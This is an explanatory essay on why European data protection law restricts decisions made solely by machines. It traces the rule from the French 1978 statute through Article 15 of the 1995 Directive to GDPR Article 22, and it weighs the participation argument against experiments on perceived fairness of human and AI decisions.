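# Why the law limits decisions about people made solely by machines

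## What a solely automated decision is and when the law restricts it

European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions that machines make about them without human judgement. The rule goes back to a French statute of 1978. The European Union (1995) adopted a version of it for all member states as Article 15 of the Data Protection Directive, and an altered version is now Article 22 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. Legislators and scholars have defended the rule for different reasons, some related to error and others to dignity, and those reasons are hard to weigh without knowing which decisions the rule covers.

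Suppose a woman applies online for a loan. The lender's system calculates a score of 540 from her payment history and current debts, and refuses her because the cut-off is 600. Nobody at the lender looks at her application. The refusal is a solely automated decision, which is a decision about a person whose outcome no human has actively assessed or influenced. People wrote the software and chose the cut-off beforehand, but none of them considered her application.

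Under the GDPR, she is the data subject, the person the data and, in this case, the decision are about. The lender is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data and is responsible for that use. The scoring is profiling, which means inferring a person's traits or likely behaviour from data by automated means. The European Union defines profiling more formally as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including their economic situation, reliability and behaviour.

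In *Minding the machine*, the legal scholar Lee Bygrave (2000) splits profiling into two steps. Software first generates a profile by searching data for patterns and deriving assumptions from them, such as that borrowers with two missed payments in a year tend to default. An organisation then applies the profile to someone and treats her accordingly. On its face, Article 15 restricted only the second step. A lender could build its scoring model subject to the rest of data protection law, and Article 15 applied when the lender used the model to refuse somebody. Article 15 was unusual because it governed a type of decision, while most data protection rules govern the handling of data. In that respect it resembled the older administrative law on how governments make decisions.

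### The elements of Article 15

Article 15 obliged member states to give every person a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The right covered decisions that had legal effects on the person or significantly affected him, and that were based solely on automated processing "intended to evaluate certain personal aspects" of him. The article's examples of these aspects were performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability and conduct. Bygrave finds four conditions in this wording: a decision, solely automated processing, effects of a certain weight, and the evaluation of personal aspects. He likens the right to a house of cards because it collapses if any one condition is missing.

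According to Bygrave, to make a decision about someone is to adopt an attitude or stance towards her that binds the decision-maker to some degree, so that action is likely to follow. A lender that called the score of 540 advice to itself would still be deciding if it refused everyone the advice went against. The word "decision" is slightly awkward for software, since we ordinarily use it for something that happens in a mind. Bygrave considers website banners that change with the visitor's browsing history and concludes that a decision does take place, because either the program's logical steps are close enough to human reasoning for the purposes of the rule, or the person responsible for the programming is the decision-maker.

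People write the programs, so if "solely" were read strictly, the rule would apply to almost no decisions. Bygrave therefore takes the word to mean that nobody actively exercises real influence on the outcome. A decision is still solely automated if an official signs it without assessing it, though it is difficult to say how much assessment is enough.

Legal effects are changes to a person's rights or duties. The loan applicant probably suffers none, because she had no right to the loan, so her case depends on the alternative, that the decision "significantly affects" her. The refusal can do so even though it leaves her where she was. Bygrave gives the example of an employer who has job applicants take psychometric tests and hires none of them. The effect on the applicants may be significant even though their situation hasn't changed.

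A 1992 draft of the directive expressly required the effect to be adverse, but the legislators later dropped the word "adversely". Bygrave doubts that this omission brings in purely beneficial decisions. He reads the condition as requiring a decision that is significantly adverse, which also excludes trivial harms. But he shows that a decision can please the person and still be a poor one. For example, a customer may be pleased when a bank's automated service tells her that she qualifies for a loan, even though the program has ignored details of her life that would have qualified her for a larger loan on better terms. Her satisfaction therefore doesn't reliably show that the decision was good for her. Feeling wronged isn't decisive either, because the legal weight of that feeling depends on whether a considerable number of other people would find it reasonable.

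The remaining requirement is the evaluation of personal aspects. Bygrave infers from the article's examples that these aspects must concern character in a broad sense, meaning someone's abilities, behaviour, preferences or needs. Blood type does not qualify, nor does reaction speed unless someone combines it with other data to judge how careful or negligent the person is. The loan applicant's score qualifies because creditworthiness is one of the article's examples.

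### What Article 22 changed

A directive obliges member states to pass their own laws, whereas a regulation applies directly. Article 22 still requires a decision based "solely" on automated processing, but it changes what effects the decision must have. The decision must now produce legal effects or affect the person "similarly significantly", so an effect that isn't legal must be about as serious as one that is. The GDPR's recitals, the numbered explanations that precede its articles, give two examples that meet this standard: online recruitment without any human intervention and "automatic refusal of an online credit application". The loan applicant's case is therefore a very clear example.

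The larger change is that the article no longer includes the phrase "personal aspects". It now refers to decisions based on "automated processing, including profiling". If automated processing may include profiling but need not, a decision can fall under Article 22 without it. In *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights*, a later book chapter, Bygrave considers this the better reading of the current law. Other commentators hold that profiling is still necessary, and he lists an earlier piece he co-wrote among the works that take this view. They have a reasonable textual argument, because the recital that mentions credit applications still describes the decision as one "evaluating personal aspects". But recitals are not binding and cannot add a condition that the article lacks. The dispute may matter less in practice, since Bygrave expects many if not most systems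 covered by Article 22 to involve profiling anyway.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), has not had to choose between the wider and narrower readings. Its first ruling on Article 22, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to meet their payment commitments and passes the figures to others. According to *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note from the London barristers' chambers Cloisters, the court listed three conditions that must all be met: a decision, sole reliance on automated processing "including profiling", and legal or similarly significant effects. The list does not include a separate test of personal aspects, which fits the wider reading. But SCHUFA's scoring plainly was profiling, so the outcome would have been the same under either reading.

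The ruling widened what counts as a decision. SCHUFA argued that it did only preparatory work and that the lenders took the decisions. *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the court rejected this argument and held that SCHUFA was itself engaged in automated decision-making. So if the 540 had come from an outside agency, the loan applicant might have had a claim against the agency as well as a grievance against the lender.

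The law makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation or made with the person's explicit consent. The GDPR is under revision, and the member states settled their negotiating position in October 2026, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

### Cases inside and outside the rule

The European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, applied the draft rule to examples in the explanatory memorandum of its *Amended proposal for a Council Directive on the protection of individuals* (1992). An explanatory memorandum gives the Commission's reasons for a proposed law. The draft covered adverse decisions that were based solely on automatic processing and applied a personality profile, a standard pattern of good or bad characteristics against which the system measured the person.

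An employer who rejects a job-seeker solely because of his results in a computerised psychological evaluation makes the kind of decision the law restricts. The job-seeker loses his chance at the job, the software has graded his personality, and the employer has applied the grade without adding any judgement. The European Commission also objected to employers using such software to mark applicants and rank them in order of preference on a personality test alone, even though ranking happens before the employer has rejected anyone.

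According to a remark about a draft of the law, the restriction does not apply when a company sends a brochure to people selected by a computer, because receiving a brochure is not an adverse decision. But that draft explicitly required a decision to be adverse, and Bygrave does not extend the remark to all advertising. Some websites use what they know about a visitor to quote her a higher price than others pay, or to withhold an offer that others see. He thinks such unfair discrimination could plausibly count as a significant effect.

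One of the European Commission's examples is a cash dispenser that refuses a customer who asks for more money than his credit limit allows. No human takes part, and the outcome is unwelcome, but the Commission placed the case outside the rule because the system defines no personality profile. It compares a request with a limit without evaluating what the customer is like. Bygrave agrees as far as Article 15 is concerned, but adds that the rule would apply if the bank had refused the money after an automated analysis of the customer's payment history, because it would then have been evaluating his creditworthiness, as it does with a loan applicant.

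But if Article 22 no longer requires profiling, the Commission's reason for excluding the cash dispenser no longer applies. The case would have to be excluded for another reason, perhaps that the effect is too slight. That reason is weaker, because a customer without cash at night could be left stranded.

Bygrave adds a case that he finds hard, in which a system decides whether someone is eligible for a retirement pension by looking only at her income and financial assets. The decision is solely automated and settles a legal entitlement, so whether Article 15 applies depends on whether income and assets are "personal aspects". Bygrave sees no obvious answer but solid grounds for including them, even though they seem at first to reveal little about character. He argues that the two together make a rudimentary personality profile, that one might infer hidden traits from the combination, and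 that they give a reasonable indication of creditworthiness, which the article names. A Norwegian official report of 1997 had reached the opposite conclusion, but it conceded that the boundary was unclear.

The word "intended" is a weak point in his argument. Article 15 applied to processing intended to evaluate personal aspects, and a pension office that checks two figures against a threshold may have no interest in the claimant's creditworthiness, even if a bank could use the same figures to assess it. On that view, the pension case seems closer to the dispenser than to the loan. The wider reading of Article 22 avoids this problem because the decision can count even if the office evaluated nothing about her.

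### Instrumental and intrinsic reasons

If the restriction were meant to prevent any refusal by a machine, the Commission should have included the dispenser. Its concern in 1992 was evidently with the use of machines to assess what people are like. There are two kinds of reason for objecting to this.

An instrumental reason for objecting to a practice rests on its results. Someone who objects to the loan refusal because scoring systems make mistakes, such as counting a stranger's unpaid bill against the applicant, has an instrumental reason. She would have to drop it if the lender's system made fewer mistakes than its loan officers. An intrinsic reason would hold even if the results were as good as those of human decisions, or better. To tell the two apart, imagine two lenders that reject exactly the same people, with the same errors and at the same speed. At one, a loan officer considers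 every application, and at the other, software decides alone. Any complaint that a rejected applicant could bring against only the automated lender is intrinsic.

Four reasons for the rule dominate the discussion. The European Commission argued in 1990 that people lose their part in decisions about them when powerful institutions decide using only stored data. In 1992 it warned that a machine's result looks more objective than it is, and that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight. Bygrave interprets these remarks as a worry that a person's data shadow, the image formed by the records and inferences held about them, displaces the living person. He also sees a threat to human dignity, the standing that forbids treating any person as a mere object.

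These do not fit neatly into the two kinds. If the lender had listened to the loan applicant, she might have told it that one of the debts in her file was someone else's, and her score would have risen. She might also think the lender owed her a hearing even if every figure in the file was correct and it would have refused the loan anyway.

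## The first reasons, from the French law of 1978 to the European directive of 1995

The European rule began in France, after a scandal that had little to do with automated decisions. In the early 1970s the French government was planning SAFARI, the *Système automatisé pour les fichiers administratifs et le répertoire des individus*, which would have used one identifying number per person across all public registers and files. If a tax office and a public hospital each keep a file on the same man under different references, matching the files means comparing names and dates of birth, which is slow and leads to mistakes. If both files carry the same number, a computer can match them at once, and can do the same for the whole population.

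Vitalis notes in *Informatique et liberté* that the secrecy around the SAFARI project did nothing to calm people's fears. The project's name didn't help either. In March 1974 *Le Monde* printed a headline that linked it to a hunt for French people. The government renamed the project a register for the identification of natural persons and appointed a commission to study the problem. Unlike earlier groups of experts, the commission worked in public.

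The report of the Commission informatique et libertés (1975) is often called the Tricot report. The commission recalled that the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court and the government's legal adviser, had proposed measures in 1971, and that the justice ministry had studied the question in 1972. The government had still not decided what to do in early 1974, when the press and the public reacted to SAFARI and to plans for vast data banks. The commission found few actual infringements of liberty, but it saw risks ahead and wanted people to be able to dispute the "truths" that computers produced. The government's bill followed in August 1976. In 2018, the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, still described the resulting law as a reaction to files linked through the number issued by INSEE, the national statistics institute.

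This affair was about a number that linked files, so it isn't obvious why it should have led to a rule on decisions. The data protection laws of West Germany and of the German state of Hesse, also from the 1970s, had no such rule. The connection is probably the profile. Once an authority can combine what separate offices know about a person, it can use the result to describe what sort of person they are, and then treat them according to that description. The French rule dealt with treatment based on such a description.

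### Article 2 in the bill and in the law

The rule was in Article 2 of both the bill and the law, but the two versions differed considerably. Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, reports that the government's bill prohibited courts and public administrations from making completely automated decisions but left private organisations free to make them. By the time the Sénat, the upper house, adopted its text on 17 November 1977, Article 2 also covered private organisations and had a stricter rule for courts.

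That text has two sentences. The first prohibits courts from basing any decision that involves an assessment of human behaviour on automated processing that defines the person's profile or personality. The second covers administrative and private decisions that involve such an assessment, but it adds the word *seul*, so it prohibits such processing only as the sole basis (*seul fondement*) for the decision.

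Suppose a judge is deciding whether to release a prisoner early, and a computer profile describes him as likely to offend again. The bill would have let her weigh the profile alongside the prison's account of him and her own impression, because the decision would not then have been fully automated. The law as passed barred her from basing the decision even partly on the profile. A bank manager could still use a similar profile to refuse a borrower a loan, as long as something else also supported the refusal.

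Djeffal concludes that the law prohibited even decision-support systems in the judiciary. That reading is a little broader than the law's wording. Article 2 does not seem to rule out a program that supports a judge's decision without defining anyone's personality, such as one that finds earlier judgments or works out whether a claim is out of time.

The bill would not have protected a loan applicant refused by software alone, because her lender is private. The enacted law probably did, since a score that draws on her payment history assesses her behavior. The law less clearly covered a pension office that checks only income and assets, because those figures describe a claimant's means more than her behavior.

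The two houses disagreed enough over the bill to need a joint committee, but Article 2 kept the same wording in the final text, which the Sénat adopted on 21 December 1977. The law is dated 6 January 1978. Its first article requires computing to serve every citizen and forbids it to harm human identity, human rights, private life or liberties. Privacy is only one item in this list, and human identity is listed before it.

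### The reasons in Thyraud's report

Senator Jacques Thyraud reported on the bill for the Sénat's law committee in November 1977. In Djeffal's summary, Thyraud feared that decisions would lose their "humane character", though he acknowledged that human decisions could be "fallible". His argument seems to be that a decision about someone's behaviour should have a humane character, which a decision made by a machine alone lacks, so a human should go on deciding even if that means accepting some mistakes.

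Since Thyraud conceded the mistakes, he can't have rested his case on machines being less accurate than people. That makes his reason look intrinsic, but much depends on what he meant by "humane". He might have meant that one person should answer to another's judgement, whatever the outcome. He might also have meant that a human judge notices illness or remorse that isn't in the file, in which case he was partly claiming that human decisions turn out better. The few words that Djeffal quotes fit both readings.

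Thyraud also warned of a general "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". An official who makes an unwelcome decision has a motive to avoid the blame for it. If a computer supplies the answer, she can say that the computer decided, and the person affected finds nobody who will defend or change the decision. Thyraud was especially worried about cases in which a computer would have to interpret the law. An official who decides whether a claimant made a "reasonable effort" to find work has more to answer for than one who calculates a pension from a fixed formula, because she has to choose between defensible readings of the phrase.

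This worry may help to explain why Parliament treated courts more strictly. Under a ban on decisions based *solely* on a profile, a judge could still avoid responsibility by relying on the profile and adding a sentence of her own. Barring profiles from any part of the basis for a judgment removes that option. But this explanation is incomplete, because officials also interpret the law, and Parliament let them use profiles as part of their grounds.

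The report's example from abroad was the "crime coefficients" of the United States, presumably figures for how likely someone was to commit a crime. Djeffal finds the choice remarkable because the recent debate about regulating algorithms also began with predictions of reoffending presented to American courts. The example shows that such tools existed in 1977, but not that they had led to worse or less humane judgments. It is also much more relevant to courts than to banks or employers.

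### From a French law to a European proposal

The idea spread slowly. Celeste and De Gregorio, in *Digital Humanism*, point out that the first two international texts on data protection contained no such rule. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, issued its guidelines in 1980, and the Council of Europe's treaty, Convention 108, followed in 1981. In 1983 the German constitutional court warned, in a judgment on the census, that authorities could combine data into a nearly complete personality profile while the person had no adequate way to check its accuracy or control its use. But the court did not consider decisions that a machine might make from the profile. Celeste and De Gregorio describe the French statute as the only one in Europe that regulated automated decisions before the directive, while Djeffal allows for a very few others. All three agree that the French law influenced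 the European rule.

The French law's influence is easy to see in the first draft of the directive, part of the European Commission's *Commission Communication on the protection of individuals* (1990). Article 14 of the draft gave people a right to be free from decisions in which an administration or private body assessed their conduct, if the sole basis was automatic processing that defined their profile or personality. This is nearly a translation of the second sentence of Article 2 of the French law. The draft left out the French sentence about courts, and it replaced a prohibition on organisations with a right for the person affected.

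The Commission's reasons only partly matched Thyraud's. Thyraud had worried about how computers would change the people who make decisions. In 1990 the Commission was more concerned that the people affected by decisions could lose their influence over powerful institutions. In 1992 it returned to the decision-maker, who might trust a seemingly objective result too much and so give up his own responsibility. Djeffal sees the French theme of responsibility in the 1992 statement.

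The European Parliament approved the proposal with amendments on 11 March 1992, "virtually unanimously" according to the European Commission. According to Djeffal, Parliament accepted that some automated decisions might be necessary, so it added exceptions. In return, it gave people a right to learn and challenge the information and arguments behind an automated result that went against them. That idea was also French. Article 3 of the 1978 law already let people know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing when its results were used against them, much as the Tricot report had wanted.

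### The drafts of 1990, 1992 and 1995

The Commission's amended proposal of October 1992 moved the rule to its own article, and the directive of 1995 reworded it again. The main conditions changed as follows.

| | French law, 1978 | First draft, 1990 | Amended draft, 1992 | Directive, 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | Courts (stricter rule), administrations, private bodies | Administrations, private bodies | Administrations, private bodies | Anyone within the directive's scope |
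| **Must the decision assess conduct?** | Yes | Yes | No | No, conduct is one example among several |
| **What the processing does** | Defines a profile or personality | Defines a profile or personality | Defines a personality profile | Is intended to evaluate personal aspects |
| **Effect on the person** | None specified | None specified | Adverse | Legal or significant |
| **Exceptions in the article** | None | None | Contracts and legislation, with safeguards | Contracts and legislation, with safeguards |

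The 1992 draft widened the rule by dropping the reference to conduct. Under the 1990 draft, an employer who rejected a job-seeker because of a computerised psychological test could have argued that the test assessed the applicant's temperament, not his conduct. The 1992 draft closed off this argument because it required only that the processing had defined a personality profile.

The same phrase could make the rule narrower for borrowers. A credit score of 540 is some indication of a woman's reliability with money, but a lender might have argued that a single number was not a personality profile. The final text avoided this problem by referring to "certain personal aspects" and giving creditworthiness as an example. Conduct, which had earlier been a condition that every case had to meet, returned as another example in the same list.

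The effect that a decision had to have on a person changed between the drafts and the final directive. The 1990 draft required no particular effect, so its wording could have covered a shop that profiled customers' past behaviour to choose who should receive a catalogue. The 1992 draft required the decision to be adverse, which excluded the catalogue but not a small disadvantage, such as a parcel that arrives a day later because of the customer's profile. The directive instead required a legal or significant effect, which would almost certainly exclude the late parcel. Its text also dropped the requirement that the decision be adverse, although Bygrave interprets the directive as retaining it.

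Djeffal describes the development as a general prohibition that became a more nuanced rule. This is right in one respect, since the directive contains exceptions that were in neither the French article nor the first draft. The Commission refused in 1992 to add the person's consent to these exceptions. But the French rule never banned all automated decisions. It applied only where someone assessed human behaviour using a profile, and in that respect the directive was broader than the law that inspired it.

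*Directive 95/46/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1995) also fell short in criminal cases. The final text no longer mentioned administrative or private decisions, so its wording could cover a court, but the directive did not apply to the state's activities in areas of criminal law. The European rule would therefore not have covered a judge who sentenced a man on the basis of a "crime coefficient", the example that had alarmed the French legislators. The directive's own examples came mostly from work and credit.

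### Disagreement in the Council

The directive also needed the agreement of the member states' governments, which negotiated in the Council. Djeffal, relying on a legal commentary by Ulf Brühann, reports that they disagreed about whether to include a rule on automated decisions. He doesn't say which governments opposed it or why, so they may have objected to the rule's content or simply to having one more rule.

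The governments argued in private. When a member of the British parliament asked in December 1993 how far the states agreed on particular articles, the minister Peter Lloyd would say only that the range of views was "very wide" (*HC Deb 03 December 1993 vol 233 c779W*, 1993). CIPIL, a law centre at the University of Cambridge, has since collected the negotiating papers, which run to more than 1,400 pages. They include Ireland's April 1991 comments on the chapter about data subjects' rights, and comments from the Banking Federation in February 1993.

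Some governments disliked the directive as a whole. According to the European Parliament's *Protection des données à caractère personnel* (1994), a large majority of delegations at a Council meeting on 16 June 1994 considered the directive necessary and urgent, while four wanted to know more about its costs first and found many of its provisions too detailed. In November the British government told its parliament, in Hansard's *HC Deb 28 November 1994 vol 250 cc507-9W* (1994), that it disagreed with the principle of a directive and with the Commission's specific proposals, which it called over-prescriptive, burdensome and very costly. A government with these objections had little reason to welcome a new right against automated decisions, but its complaint about cost was directed especially at data held on paper and is not evidence that it objected to this rule in particular.

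By the summer of 1994, the negotiators were already referring to the rule in other provisions. The Council of the European Union's *Outcome of Proceedings* (1994) records a working party's meeting on 4 and 5 July. The draft it discussed gave people a right to know the logic involved in the automatic processing of their data, "at least" where it led to decisions made solely by machines, which Article 16 then covered. A note describes this wording as a compromise by the presidency (the government chairing the talks) that the delegations had yet to confirm. The delegations had apparently disagreed about how much of a system's logic people should be able to learn.

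The same draft let member states restrict certain rights for reasons such as national security or the investigation of crime. These included the right to know a system's logic, but not the right against automated decisions. A state could therefore have used this clause to keep a system's workings secret, but not to let the system decide alone. The Council adopted its common position on 20 February 1995, and the directive followed on 24 October.

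### A danger that lay mostly ahead

For two decades, the people who argued for the rule were concerned mainly with what computers might do in the future. In 1975, the Commission informatique et libertés had found few infringements. Djeffal observes that the French legislators feared databases as a present threat but treated automated decisions as a distant scenario, with no specific technical system in mind. In 1992, the European Commission still described the danger as something that "may become a major problem in future".

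Djeffal reads this last remark as an admission that there was no problem at the time. That goes slightly too far, because something that may become a major problem can already be a minor one. The Commission's example of an employer ranking applicants by a computerised personality test didn't depend on any future invention, and neither did the American coefficients.

Still, the legislators had little experience of automated decisions to draw on. In his warning about responsibility, Thyraud was predicting how officials would behave once computers could give them answers, and later experience could confirm or refute this. His wish to keep decisions humane was harder to test, at least if he valued a human judge for more than the results. When the Commission proposed the GDPR in 2012, the technology was no longer hypothetical. Djeffal notes that the Commission was by then also concerned that fear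 of constant monitoring would put people off useful services.

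## Taking part in decisions about oneself

When the European Commission first explained the rule in 1990, it wanted to protect a person's interest in "participating in the making of decisions which are of importance to him", and it did not mention mistakes by machines. Powerful public and private institutions were using extensive profiles of people. If they made a decision about someone solely from his "data shadow", he would lose the ability to influence it.

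Bygrave quotes the passage in full and locates it on page 29 of the 1990 proposal. Djeffal attributes it to the European Commission's second draft, but his footnote cites the same page of the 1990 proposal. The Commission neither repeated nor withdrew the argument when it explained the rewritten article in 1992.

According to Djeffal, the passage contains an assumption that automation would create an imbalance of power between individuals and institutions. Banks and welfare offices had power over people long before they had computers, so automation can't have created the whole imbalance. More plausibly, people used to have a little influence despite the imbalance, because an institution that wanted to know something about them usually had to ask them.

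### The argument in steps

The Commission's reasoning takes up two sentences. Spelled out, it runs roughly as follows:

1. People have a claim to influence decisions that matter to them.
2. Powerful institutions can now make such decisions from stored profiles alone.
3. A decision made from a stored profile alone leaves no point at which the person can speak.
4. Such decisions therefore deny people something they have a claim to, and the law should let people refuse them.

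The claim to influence decisions about oneself is too broad. A man whose partner is thinking of leaving him has a great deal at stake, but no right to a hearing. The Commission's reference to powerful institutions narrows the claim to a more defensible one, that an organisation with power over someone should let her influence decisions it makes about her in particular.

Even this narrower claim could rest on the idea that participation matters in itself or that it leads to better results, and the Commission did not choose between them. Its phrase "interest in participating" sounds as if participation matters in itself, but its concern with influence suggests that it also cared about results.

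Lawyers had long accepted a similar claim against public authorities. Bygrave thinks the rule arguably has its roots in due process and "natural justice", the principles under which an authority must hear someone before it decides against him. Article 15 extended something like this to banks and employers. Bygrave expected it to make more difference in the private sector than in government, at least in countries where people already had broad rights to appeal against official decisions.

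The point about stored profiles was partly a prediction, and in 2000 Bygrave explained why he thought it likely. Organisations that assessed people for credit, insurance or welfare had mostly collected data from those people for each assessment. He expected them to rely increasingly on data already held in other organisations' databases, until computers could decide without any specific input from the person. Norway had already automated much of the decision-making in its housing aid scheme.

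People lose a chance to speak when an office takes facts about them from a register instead of asking them. A housing office that asks a tenant what rent she pays also gives her a chance to mention that she is about to lose her job. If the office looks up the rent in a register, she may not know that anyone is deciding about her.

The argument's weakest step is the inference that people have no say when decisions rely on stored profiles. Someone who applies for a loan online gives the lender some information, although she can only answer the questions on the form, which may have no box for saying that a debt isn't hers. A lender could add that box and still let software decide. So even if people have a claim to influence decisions about themselves, the argument supports a right to be heard at least as well as it supports a right to refuse automated decisions.

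### What taking part could mean

"Participating" could mean that the lender hears the applicant, that she can correct the facts it uses, that she can argue about its criteria, or that she has some power over the outcome. In practice, an applicant can have one of these without the others.

Correcting facts is the easiest form of participation to provide. If a loan applicant's file lists a stranger's debt, she needs a way to have it removed and her score recalculated. Data protection law gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected whether a person or a machine uses it, so she doesn't need a special rule on automated decisions. But the right helps her only if she knows the debt is in her file, and it helps more if she finds out before the lender refuses her.

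Now suppose every entry is correct. The score is low because she has moved house three times in two years, and the model treats frequent moves as a sign of unreliability. She moved because the hospital training her as a doctor sent her to three different towns. With no errors to correct, she has to argue that her moves shouldn't count against her, and somebody or something has to be able to act on that argument.

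An Australian scheme for recovering welfare debts, widely known as robodebt, shows why this difference matters. Bygrave mentions it as an example of a system in which people must go to great lengths to prove their innocence, even when there is solid evidence of error. The scheme divided a person's annual income evenly across fortnights and compared the result with what she had reported when she claimed benefits. If her work was irregular, the supposed debt could be false even though the annual figure was accurate. A claimant might disprove her own debt with old payslips, but somebody had to challenge the averaging itself to help everyone else.

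No one seriously proposes giving people power over the outcome, since an applicant could then award herself a loan. Consent gives people limited power, because they can refuse to let a machine decide. Article 15 gave them less than its wording suggests. According to Bygrave, if someone successfully invoked the right, the controller only had to review critically the criteria behind the decision. It did not have to change or add to them, although the review might lead it to do so.

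The Commission's "capacity to influence" must mean more than a right to be heard but less than a veto. It seems to require that a person have a realistic chance of changing the result if what she says is good enough.

Article 15 came closest to this in its exception for contracts. A controller could rely on the exception if it granted the person's request or took suitable measures to protect her interests, such as "arrangements allowing him to put his point of view". A controller could arguably satisfy that wording even if nobody read what she submitted. Bygrave therefore infers two further requirements from the article's purpose, which are sensible but not in the text: the people formally responsible for the decision must receive the person's view and take it into account, and she must be able to express it before the decision is final.

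The exception for granted requests fits the participation argument poorly. It rests on the assumption that people who get what they asked for have no complaint. Bygrave imagines an employer that hires someone solely on the results of psychometric tests. The new employee might find the tests demeaning, or they might fail to show that she was qualified for a better position. If she has an interest in taking part in the decision, she still has it when she gets the job. The legislators apparently thought that having a say mattered mainly to people who would otherwise be refused.

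A human assessment doesn't guarantee participation either. In 1992 the European Commission suggested that a lender whose software had scored an applicant badly could postpone its answer until it had made a "flesh-and-blood" study of the case. An employee could study the case carefully without asking the applicant anything.

### Experiments on voice and fairness

Psychologists had been studying what people value in a hearing for years before the directive. *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, published by Lind, Kanfer and Earley in 1990, reported an experiment designed to separate the effect of being heard from the effect of having influence. The experimenter set students a goal for a work task. Some students could give their opinion beforehand, some only afterwards, when it could no longer affect the goal, and the rest not at all.

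The students who could speak only after the decision still judged the procedure fairer than those who could not speak at all did, and those who spoke beforehand judged it fairest. The students' sense of control over the goal explained only part of the benefit of speaking.

This finding gives some support to the intrinsic reading, since people valued a hearing that could not improve their result. It is also a warning, because an institution can apparently make people feel better treated by listening to them after it has made up its mind, which would leave them with the same lack of influence that worried the Commission. The experiment involved students doing a small task, with no machine, so it can't show whether a hearing before a machine has the same effect.

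In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) report two experiments in which people judged the fairness of legal proceedings led by a human or an AI judge. They varied whether the party received a hearing and whether people could interpret the decision. Participants rated the AI proceedings as less fair overall, but a hearing and an interpretable decision each narrowed the gap.

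The participants' explanations for the gap fit poorly with the Commission's argument. Their preference for human judges came more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from doubts about whether the party had enough opportunity to speak or whether the judge understood the party's perspective. Chen and colleagues conclude that the public may not see the human advantage in fairness as irreducible, because in some circumstances people considered the robot court no less fair than the human one.

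If lost participation were people's main objection to automated decisions, the opportunity to speak should have explained more of the gap. The participants seem to have worried mainly that the machine would get the case wrong. Widespread unease about machine judges is therefore weak evidence that lost participation is a reason to limit automated decisions. The Commission could still be right, because its claim was about what institutions owe people, and someone can have a right to a hearing even if its absence isn't what bothers most observers.

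Explanations have a similar effect to hearings. In *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach gave 4,250 online participants short descriptions of decisions about where to send refugees, who should get daycare places and whom a university should admit. People again rated automated decisions as less fair than human ones in all three settings. Giving reasons made both kinds of decision seem fairer, and reasons that dealt with the individual's circumstances largely closed the gap. A rejected student who learns which grades counted against her has something to respond to, unlike one who is told only that demand was high.

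The most recent large study, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), tested a different remedy, human review of an algorithm's recommendation. In two experiments, a total of 7,651 participants judged decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Each decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. Even minimal human review eliminated the fairness gap overall. It closed the gap fully among White and conservative participants but only partly among some others.

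A reviewer who barely looks at the recommendation gives the defendant almost no more influence than the algorithm did. If most observers are satisfied with such a review, their sense of fairness does not reliably show whether the defendant took part. All three of these recent studies also asked people to assess decisions described to them, and a person whose own bail is at stake might care more about being able to speak.

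### Officials who decide from files

One obvious objection to the Commission is that human officials have always decided about people from files. A loan officer in 1970 could read a file, refuse the application and post a letter without speaking to the customer. Bygrave himself points out that people faced obscure decisions long before machine learning. Credit scoring in the United States was hard to understand before the 1970s, and some French daycare places have been allocated through opaque cronyism. He cites the legal scholar Malcolm Langford, who argues that the aim should be to minimise danger from machines and humans alike.

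If the rule exists to let people take part in decisions about themselves, it seems to cover the wrong cases. It does not apply to a loan officer who decides without speaking to the applicant, but it could apply to software that questions her for an hour and recalculates her score after every answer.

One answer is that the loan officer could have phoned the applicant, or read a letter from them and changed his mind, even if no procedure told him to. Software that accepts only twelve fields of data cannot use any other information. This difference is real but smaller than it looks, because an official's ability to listen does not give the applicant a right to be heard.

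A better answer is that an automated system can affect far more people. A loan officer who ignores his customers affects only the people he serves, and they may find a more attentive officer at another branch. A lender that builds its system without any way to respond denies every applicant a say. If several lenders buy their scores from the same agency, going elsewhere may not help. The Commission's mention of "powerful" institutions makes most sense in such cases, since people have less need of a say in decisions they can easily escape.

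Even so, scale is a reason to worry more about automated decisions, but not exclusively about them. On the participation argument, the silent loan officer also wrongs the applicant. The Commission identified a good reason to restrict decisions that people cannot influence, and a large and growing number of these are solely automated.

### Letting the machine hear the person

The opposite objection is that an automated procedure could include a hearing. The lender's system could show the applicant her data before deciding, ask whether anything is wrong, and recalculate the score once she proves the debt isn't hers. This might give her more opportunity to correct the facts than a busy loan officer would. Arguments about criteria were much harder for software to handle in 1990, but a language model can now read her explanation of the three house moves and adjust the assessment.

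The Commission wrote about the capacity to influence decisions, and an applicant has that capacity if a good argument reliably changes the result, even if no person is listening. Someone who still objects must be relying on a different reason, perhaps that a person should answer for the decision or that it is degrading to plead with a machine. I therefore think the case for participation supports a right to be heard, but not a ban on decisions made solely by machines.

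In May 2018 the Council of Europe adopted a similar rule in Convention 108+, the modernised version of its data protection treaty. Article 9(1)(a), which Djeffal quotes, gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing "without having his or her views taken into consideration".

Because of those last words, a controller that properly considers a person's views does not infringe the right under the convention, even if it then makes the decision by machine. Article 22 of the GDPR instead restricts the automated decision itself and brings in the person's views as a safeguard when an exception applies. If the exception is a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

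The convention also expressly requires that the applicant's view be considered, which Bygrave had to infer from the purpose of Article 15. The GDPR gives her a right to express her view but doesn't expressly require anyone to consider it. The convention's explanatory report adds that she should be able to show that data, such as the stranger's debt, are inaccurate before the controller uses them, or that a profile doesn't suit her situation, as with the three house moves.

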